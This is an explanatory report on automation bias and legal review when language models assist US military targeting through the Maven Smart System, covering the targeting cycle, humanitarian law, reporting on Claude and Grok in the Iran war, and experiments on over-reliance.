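# Automation bias and legal review when language models assist military targeting decisions

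## How language models entered military targeting

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends a course of action while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to choose targets. The software sorts intelligence, ranks possible targets and drafts strike options, and an officer accepts or rejects the result. Since late 2024 the main American system, the Maven Smart System, has included a language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are well-known language models.

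The officer's approval is the safeguard in this arrangement, but there are two long-standing reasons to question how well it works. Psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, well before language models existed. Lawyers disagree about whether the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of a 1977 treaty requires of states also covers a model that nobody built as a weapon. Both issues depend on which steps of targeting the software is used for and what the officer still has to find out.

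### The targeting cycle

Military staffs treat targeting as a cycle that repeats until the fighting ends. Forces name and group the steps differently, but an eight-step version covers them all.

1. Finding. Drones, satellites, radar, intercepted calls and informants produce far more material than a staff can look through. Software searches it for signs of military activity. Analysts decide what deserves a closer look, but they choose mainly from what the software has surfaced.
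2. Identifying. An analyst has to settle what the object is: a missile launcher, say, or a lorry carrying pipes. Software proposes a label, often with a confidence score, and the analyst accepts or changes it.
3. Verifying. Analysts look for separate evidence that the label is right and that the object still has a military use. Software can collect the relevant files in seconds. A person judges whether they are good enough and recent enough.
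4. Prioritising. Staff put the targets in order, according to how much each strike would advance the commander's aims, and match them to weapons and units. Software can propose both the order and the match. The commander, or an officer acting for the commander, settles them.
5. Legal review. A military lawyer advises whether the planned strike would be lawful. Software can estimate the blast area and the number of civilians inside it. This review concerns a single strike, whereas an Article 36 review concerns a type of weapon before any force uses it.
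6. Approval. A commander with the authority to order the attack decides. The software's part is to present the file.
7. Strike. Software formats the order and sends it to the unit. The crew carries out the attack and, until it releases the weapon, can call it off.
8. Assessment. Analysts judge the damage and advise whether to strike again. Software compares images, processes damage reports and updates the target list, and the staff start over.

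One pass through the targeting cycle can take days or minutes. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) put the lead time for planning American air sorties at 72 hours, and they think decision-support software could shorten it greatly. A crew that spots a mobile launcher has to answer the same questions while the launcher is still in view.

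Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that US commanders draw a similar line between AI that supports the "kill chain", the military's name for the targeting process, and AI that controls it. Cooper's promise covers only the final approval, so software can still shape everything the commander sees before deciding. If the software misses a launcher, nobody reviews that launcher, and if an analyst accepts a wrong label, the commander receives a file that looks sound but is based on the mistake.

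### The rules for each attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, sets three basic rules that the lawyer and the commander must apply. Their standard wording is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the basic rules as custom that binds every state.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Software that works from stored records may therefore identify a target that is no longer lawful, such as a barracks that has since become a block of flats.

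Proportionality applies even when the target is military. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect before the attack, regardless of the outcome. There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

Precautions in attack are the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit harm to civilians. Planners must choose weapons and tactics accordingly, and must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so fast software can help a reviewer by providing more evidence, but can also hinder the review by presenting the next target before the reviewer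 has finished with the current one.

### Three kinds of software that share a name

News reports often describe "AI" as choosing targets but don't specify the type of program. At least three types are involved, and they fail in different ways.

Image-recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled. Given a frame of drone video, it draws a box round an object and attaches a label with a score. It errs by missing objects or labelling them wrongly. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, was originally this kind of program. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that its developers meant it to sort through drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts.

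A data-fusion platform combines many streams of data, usually on a map or dashboard. Much of it is ordinary database and display software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military decision-support system by six functions, most of which describe such a platform. The system takes in and organises data of all kinds, generates information to suit each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives everyone the same underlying picture, and connects to older systems so that nobody has to retype data. They suggest that such a system could give an artillery officer at a corps headquarters a list of likely threats, an order of priority and a proposal for which unit should fire. The characteristic danger is an out-of-date record, because the error reaches everyone who uses the shared picture.

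Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. When a user asks a question, the model builds its reply piece by piece from the patterns it has learned and any documents that the user or connected software has supplied. When it makes an error, it often produces a false sentence that reads just like the true ones around it. Developers call such a model general-purpose because they build it for no particular task. A written instruction, a set of files and a link to other programs can turn the same model into a coding assistant, a translator or an aide to an intelligence analyst. Olson (2026) notes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the model American forces used against Iran can also draft a marketing email.

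A single product can combine image recognition, a data platform and a language model, which is part of why reporters conflate them. Image recognition might mark a vehicle, the platform might attach its position and history, and the language model might write the summary that the approving officer reads. An error from any of the three would then look the same to the officer, because it would appear as a line in that summary.

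### The Maven Smart System

Maven, built by Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform. Today it is mainly a data-fusion platform with the other two kinds of software attached. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, first tested it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. The director of the agency that handles American satellite intelligence reported 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences.

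The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, sped up the adoption of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*) that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

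Two weeks into the war, the AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven at a Palantir conference. According to Klare's account of the talk, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use. A commander could pick a target and then a strike package by clicking on a screen, "all from one system", in Stanley's words. For an officer in a hurry, this is plainly better than consulting eight or nine systems. But the evidence for a target and the proposal to strike it then come through the same platform, so a reviewer who wants a second, independent source may have to look outside it.

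The best-known claim about Maven concerns staff numbers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022, 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The difference may not all be due to Maven, because communications, mapping and much else also changed in those 19 years. The comparison also leaves out errors, so it doesn't show whether the 20 made more or fewer of them than the 2,000. Some of the other 1,980 presumably did clerical work that is no longer needed, but others may have caught mistakes.

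Retellings tend to omit that the corps got this result about two years before Maven included a language model, so the 20-for-2,000 figure is not evidence of what language models add.

The figures for the war itself measure speed. Reports commonly give more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Stanley later told a court that US forces had hit 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The title of a video of Cooper's 11 March briefing, which CSET cites, gives 5,500 targets, and the White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days. The daily average therefore fell from around 500 targets over the first four days (one roughly every three minutes) to about 340 over all 38 days (one roughly every four minutes).

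The strike rate does not show that an officer had three or four minutes to check each target, because planners usually prepare many targets before a war starts and many teams can work at once. Neither Stanley nor the White House said how long reviews took. It is still reasonable to worry that reviews may be rushed. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned in remarks that Klare quotes that approval could become "a mere formality". People have raised the same concern about the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war, though it is unclear whether AI played any part in it.

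Other armed forces have comparable platforms. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with systems for both tactical and strategic decisions. They write that these systems differ substantially but all use data, software and AI to gather and parse intelligence, usually for targeting. A platform can do this without a language model, so these examples show how widely decision support has spread, but not how far language models have spread with it.

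### What the language models did

That American forces used a language model in the Iran war is well established. What they used it for is much less clear.

Klare dates the arrival of Claude in Maven to late 2024. In July 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, the Pentagon struck deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to develop military uses of their models. On 19 February 2026, nine days before the war's first strikes, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, where targeting happens, and that the other three companies' models were confined to unclassified systems.

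The firmest evidence of wartime use comes from Stanley, a named official with direct responsibility. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), published on 17 March, Stanley said the Pentagon would need more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The usual source for the tasks involved is the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Olson, which reported that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". These terms are broad enough that "target identification" could mean either that Claude proposed new targets or that an analyst asked it to summarise forty reports about a site already on the list. Summarising reports is a much smaller role, though an error in the summary could still mislead its readers.

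Klare goes further, writing that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, by this account, the system can process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. If this is right, software now proposes the order in which targets are attacked, and a person edits the proposal. But Klare names no source for the passage and doesn't separate what Claude does from what Maven does. Any database can filter a list by category. Ranking by strategic importance might involve a language model assessing documents, or it might use a formula that someone at Palantir or on a commander's staff wrote in advance. These two methods would need very different kinds of checking.

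The most concrete description of a language model ranking targets comes from a March 2026 article, *A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*. An unnamed official explained that staff would give the model a list of potential targets and ask it to analyse the information and rank them, and people would then check the output. As "could" in the headline indicates, the official was describing a possible use and did not confirm that anyone was working this way. Later accounts dropped that qualification. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, for instance, says the same official reveals how generative AI "is being used" in the campaign against Iran, and that a list "is fed" into the system. The March article is good evidence that a defence official thought the procedure realistic enough to explain to a journalist, but not that chatbots ranked the targets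 in Iran.

A similar slippage happened in June, in coverage of a lawsuit. The civil rights organisation NAACP had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres, and Stanley supplied a statement supporting the US Justice Department's effort to have the case dismissed. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported the statement as a disclosure that xAI's model Grok had helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. In the sentence quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, however, Stanley wrote that Maven "enabled" the strikes and did not mention Grok. Stanley went on to call the example a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible, so the reporters had grounds for their reading.

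The dates make that reading hard to accept. Claude was the only model on classified systems nine days before the war, and Anthropic's products were still in use in the operation in mid-March. xAI could perhaps have got Grok into Maven in the days between, but it would have had to move quickly. Stanley was also arguing that a threat to xAI's power supply was a threat to national security, which is a reason to be generous about Grok's contribution. The statement is evidence that Grok was part of Maven by June 2026 and that targeting was among its uses, but Stanley did not explain how operators used it.

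Stanley said that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, or about 1.5 billion words. This total measures the military's general use of language models, some of it far from any strike. Stanley listed readiness and recruitment alongside targeting and intelligence as uses of Grok within Maven, and the token count does not separate them. Uses far from a strike can still be dangerous. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes forces planning to act on such a report.

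By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use, and it kept Maven but replaced Anthropic's model, Claude. In March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would use Maven without Claude (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The Pentagon can therefore replace the language model while keeping the screens and procedures around it much the same.

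Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster" than both. Michael did not compare how often the models make mistakes, which matters to the officers who review their output. An officer who has spent a year learning where one model tends to make mistakes may have to start again with the next one, even though the screen has hardly changed.

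## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. For example, the software labels a lorry as a missile launcher, and the analyst passes the label on although the drone footage shows a load of pipes. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the aid gave no alert. For example, the software doesn't mark a real launcher, and the analyst misses it but would have spotted it without the software.

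Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying pilots. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who worked with NASA, argued that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). People save effort where they can, and an aid that is usually right lets them skip checking. Other researchers blame misplaced trust, arguing that people may well look at the evidence but give the machine's answer more weight than it deserves.

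In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use these two explanations to distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. An officer who approves a strike without opening the imagery shows the weak form, which they regard as negligence. An officer shows the strong form by opening the imagery, seeing the pipes and approving the strike anyway because the software gave its label a high score. They think this officer has handed over a judgement that the job requires a person to make.

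### The founding experiments

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced an engine fire. Some pilots had an automated checklist with a wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them followed it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Because some pilots choose the wrong engine even without automation, only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the automated checklist.

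A later experiment with students measured both kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the full design of the experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. The flights contained 100 waypoint and gauge events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could settle any conflict by checking the rest of the screen.

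Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The success rate was 59% with the aid and 97% without it, though the report's discussion gives the first figure as 65%. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aided students relied too heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right a little over 80% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in its accuracy doesn't explain their over-reliance very well. Students who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

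The aided group nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The averages imply that aided users got about eleven more responses right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but in targeting, misidentifying a building is far more serious than missing a waypoint. A student who had followed the aid blindly would have scored 88, so human review added less than one correct response in a hundred.

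Skitka then ran a version with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, to test whether a second person would catch the first one's errors. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals. This casts doubt on adding people to an approval chain as a safeguard, but the student acting as co-pilot in each pair watched the same screen as the pilot and had to do multiplication problems at the same time. A second reviewer with separate evidence and no other work might do better.

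### What does not count as automation bias

Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. In this literature it means that people detect a system's malfunctions less well when they supervise it than when they do the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link it to multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. An operator who is busy on the radio and doesn't notice that a sensor feed has frozen is complacent. Automation bias affects decisions, such as when an analyst accepts a wrong target label, and can happen even when the analyst has nothing else to do. The two overlap when a person fails to look, and researchers don't all distinguish them in the same way.

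Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have been better. The same group of people can make both mistakes. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. The help improved their performance, but they often failed to correct the system's errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. People using the system consistently did worse than the system would have done alone.

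An officer who accepts the software's output because of an order or a procedure isn't showing automation bias either. If a headquarters requires officers to approve everything above a certain confidence score, the person relying too much on the software is whoever wrote the rule. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom had a low opinion of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Responding to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on targets from the Lavender system, they argue that people who have no time to check cannot be called biased for not checking, and they call this wrongful use or malicious misuse instead. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those early reports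 were probably mistaken and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. The two accounts disagree about the facts, but both place the decision above the analyst's level, so retraining the analyst would not fix the problem.

Justified trust is hard to distinguish from bias. Suppose an officer knows from test results that an aid is right 95% of the time, follows it on a new target, and is wrong. The error doesn't show that the officer was biased, because someone with no other information does best by following such an aid every time, and will still be wrong on about one target in twenty.

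Jovchevski and colleagues judge over-reliance by whether the person could reasonably have found contrary evidence, meaning information that someone with the right expertise, making a proper effort, could have recognised as contradicting the aid. A photograph buried in a database that would take a day to search doesn't qualify. If nothing in the officer's file contradicted the aid, the mistake was bad luck. But the officer relied on the aid too much if last week's photograph in the same file showed laundry on the balconies of the supposed barracks, whether the officer failed to look at it or saw it and deferred to the aid.

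The officer's knowledge of the aid matters too. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, without much confidence, but defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant as high-risk. The loan officer knows that the system learned from data with few such applicants but has generally found it accurate. They rightly call this deference biased, because general accuracy is the wrong measure for a case that the system is known to handle badly. An aid that is right about 95% of all targets may be right about a much smaller share in a district where its records are a year old.

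Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing on a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which they offer as a clear case of the strong form. Twenty-eight pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 estimates, they abandoned their own figure for the AI's. Switching made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. But the pathologists could not have known whether switching would help in a given case, and the same habit would have looked sensible if most of the switches had improved the estimates. A split of 38 to 29 is also close enough to even that chance could easily produce it.

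A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence that people will defer against their own judgement. Players had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing that person's past choices. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. However, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people judged teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the number when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and in the third study, with civil servants, they were less likely to. Whether people defer to machines more than to human experts therefore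 seems to depend on the task, but an officer can rely too much on a machine even without deferring to it more than to a human expert.

### Why reliable aids can be hard to check

The two standard reviews of the field found automation bias well outside aviation. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covered 74 papers in 2012 and called the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). Lyell and Coiera, in a later review, found it even when people had only one task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. This is evidence against the older view that divided attention is the only cause. Both reviews covered conventional computer aids rather than current AI systems, as Romeo and Conti (2025) point out, so they are a guide to how people behave with automated advice in general, but not to the size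 of the effect with a language model.

Lyell and Coiera also reported that people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that checking is useful only when it finds a mistake. People find mistakes often enough with an erratic aid to keep checking it. An analyst who checks a hundred labels from a steady aid and finds them all correct may reasonably decide to spend the time on other work, and so miss an error in the next label.

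Kahn and colleagues take the finding to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That may be true, but it goes a little beyond the comparison, which was between steady and varying accuracy, because an aid's accuracy can be steady without being high.

Automation bias also depends on how much effort checking takes, which Lyell and Coiera call "verification complexity". If an analyst can check a label by glancing at a photograph, a wrong label is easy to catch. If the analyst must read six reports and work out which of them rely on the same informant, there is a strong reason to accept the answer without checking. Parasuraman and Manzey write that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action, such as a strike, than when it only supports the analysis, as an annotated map does.

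Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system with safety alerts. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect alerts raised omission errors by 33.3% compared with no alerts, and 65.8% of the students made a commission error. The students had reference material to check against, but they consulted less of it when they had the software. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors, so switching the software off would have removed that benefit.

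Experience only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. An aid that is wrong 30% of the time is presumably much worse than a hospital would tolerate, but these specialists still made errors by following it on images they were trained to read.

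### Four outcomes and the right denominator

In many laboratory studies, including the one Kahn and colleagues ran with West Point cadets, people answer a question, see advice and then answer again. If there are two possible answers and the advice differs from the person's first answer, the trial can end in four ways.

| | Person switches to the aid's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
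| Aid is right | Correct use | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion) |
| Aid is wrong | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Correct rejection |

Trials in which the person agreed with the aid from the start do not fit any of these categories. A researcher who counts every unchanged answer as a rejection of the aid's advice will record agreement as algorithm aversion.

The rate of over-reliance has to be calculated only from trials in which the aid is wrong, because a reviewer can't follow wrong advice when the advice is right. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 trials, and a reviewer follows the wrong advice in 5 of those 10. The rate is 50% when divided by the trials with wrong advice, but 5% when divided by all trials. If a worse aid is wrong in 40 of 100 trials and the reviewer still follows half of the wrong advice, the rate across all trials rises to 20% even though the reviewer's behavior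 hasn't changed, while the rate across trials with wrong advice stays at 50%.

Published figures use both denominators. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all their trials with AI advice, but in about 8.3% of those where the advice was wrong. The 7% usually cited for the pathology experiment is 38 harmful switches out of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often the pathologists followed the AI when it was wrong.

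This design cannot measure omission errors, because participants always receive advice. To measure those, researchers need events that the aid fails to announce and a second group that faces the same events without the aid, as Skitka had. Neither method shows whether people looked at the evidence before they made a mistake. Researchers can find that out by recording which files participants open and for how long, which is the only way to distinguish the officer who never saw the pipes from the one who saw them and deferred to the aid.

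### A worked example

This invented example shows how a more accurate aid can combine with weaker review. An aid makes 1,000 recommendations and is 95% accurate, so 50 are wrong. Reviewers see an error about once every twenty files, so they stay fairly alert and catch 60% of the errors. A new version is 99% accurate, and errors become so rare that reviewers catch only 20% of them. Because the new version is also fast, the headquarters soon uses it for ten times as many recommendations.

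| Accuracy | Recommendations | Errors | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

At equal volume the new version is safer, with 8 errors getting through instead of 20, even though the review has become much worse. The reviewers' catch rate alone does not show this. The advantage disappears once the volume reaches two and a half times the old level. At ten times the volume, four times as many errors get through as before, all with an officer's approval.

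The headquarters would struggle to detect any of this from its own records. Experimenters know which advice is wrong because they planted it, whereas a staff in wartime usually has only a log of what its officers approved. In the example, if the reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, they approve 99.8% of what the new version proposes, compared with 99% for perfect reviewers.

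## Experiments on military and national security decisions

Only a few experiments have tested how people use advice in military decisions, and most of their participants have been civilians or students. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024) describes by far the largest, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

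Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a defence researcher, studied how people's knowledge of AI affects their willingness to follow it. In 2022 polling firms surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's whole adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

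Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used a guide to its distinguishing features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then completed ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could see only some of the features clearly.

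In most rounds, participants then saw a message with a teammate's identification of the aircraft and could keep or change their own answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the identification was right. They also varied whether the teammate was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

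Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to follow it about as often as they should. They scored each participant's AI background using quiz questions, exposure to news about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. In their statistical model, the rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for the lowest scores, rose to 25% for intermediate scores, and fell to 16% for the highest.

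The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who accepted only good advice could have the same switching rate as someone who accepted only bad advice. An appendix to Horowitz and Kahn's paper gives more direct evidence from people who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right. About half of the switches were corrections among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with a lot. This suggests that people who know more about AI use its advice better.

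The high end of the curve also rests on little data. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both quiz questions entirely right. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and the highest score was 0.86. The paper's coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86 they give a little under 20%, about the same as for people with no AI background. So the data support a modest rise in switching among people with some knowledge of AI, but not the claim that experts switch less than novices.

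Many participants also seem to have been guessing. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5. It makes sense to take advice on a task you can't do, and participants who got every practice round wrong did change their answers more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those who got every round right (18%).

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. They later tested that assumption.

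### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a small bonus towards the course mark, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

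The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, because a hidden feature in the harder ones could make the advice impossible to check. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these easier rounds, and the public in 9.0%. However, a regression in the same paper gives rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

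The lower figures are errors as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, while the regression uses only those in which the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues don't report how many trials with wrong advice each group had, but they randomised whether the advice was right, so it should be about half of the group's easier trials with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
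| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The small remaining differences arise because the regression adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and seems to leave out people who didn't answer all the questions. On either denominator, the cadets' error rate was less than half the public's. But the regression figure for cadets is based on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

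Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). They conclude that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. But they seem to have counted every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, even when the participant's first answer already matched the AI's.

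In the roughly 258 trials where cadets received correct advice, they kept their first answer in 229 and changed it in 29. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, when they got 77% right, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of the 229. They would then have rejected correct advice about 30 times and accepted it 29 times, taking it in about half the cases where they needed it. This estimate is rough because the cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure. The public's first answers were probably less accurate still, in which case more of their unchanged answers were real rejections. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

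### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets did better partly because of their education. West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI along with military decision-making, and its graduates expect to use such systems in combat. The researchers, one of whom works at West Point, say they can't prove this explanation. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

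The cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were more sceptical of it. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. Officers ought to care about an aid's test record, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so a contractor's unfounded assurance might well sway the same cadets.

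The regression is harder to reconcile with the training explanation. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have made fewer errors, but they didn't. The gap between cadets and the public also remained after adjusting for AI background. Training could still have helped in a way the questions didn't cover, such as by building a habit of checking, but the study didn't measure that.

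The two groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, probably before ChatGPT's release that November, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much because the aircraft task hasn't changed and most people still know little about AI. They accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect three more years of exposure to AI. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were also 72% male, against 43% of the public, and a course director had asked them to take part.

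Skill at the task is perhaps the simplest alternative explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the matched public sample got 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who can see that the wing tips don't match will ignore a wrong label, whether or not they have taken a course on AI. Practice scores didn't predict errors in the regression either, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for the scores can't fully remove the difference in skill. Nobody knows why the cadets did better in the practice rounds, though they may have seen more aircraft or tried harder.

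Researchers could test the training explanation by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course before or after the experiment. Comparing new arrivals with final-year cadets in the same month would be cheaper but less conclusive. These results show that, on one task, a group of future officers over-relied on AI less than a group of young civilians did, but they do not show why.

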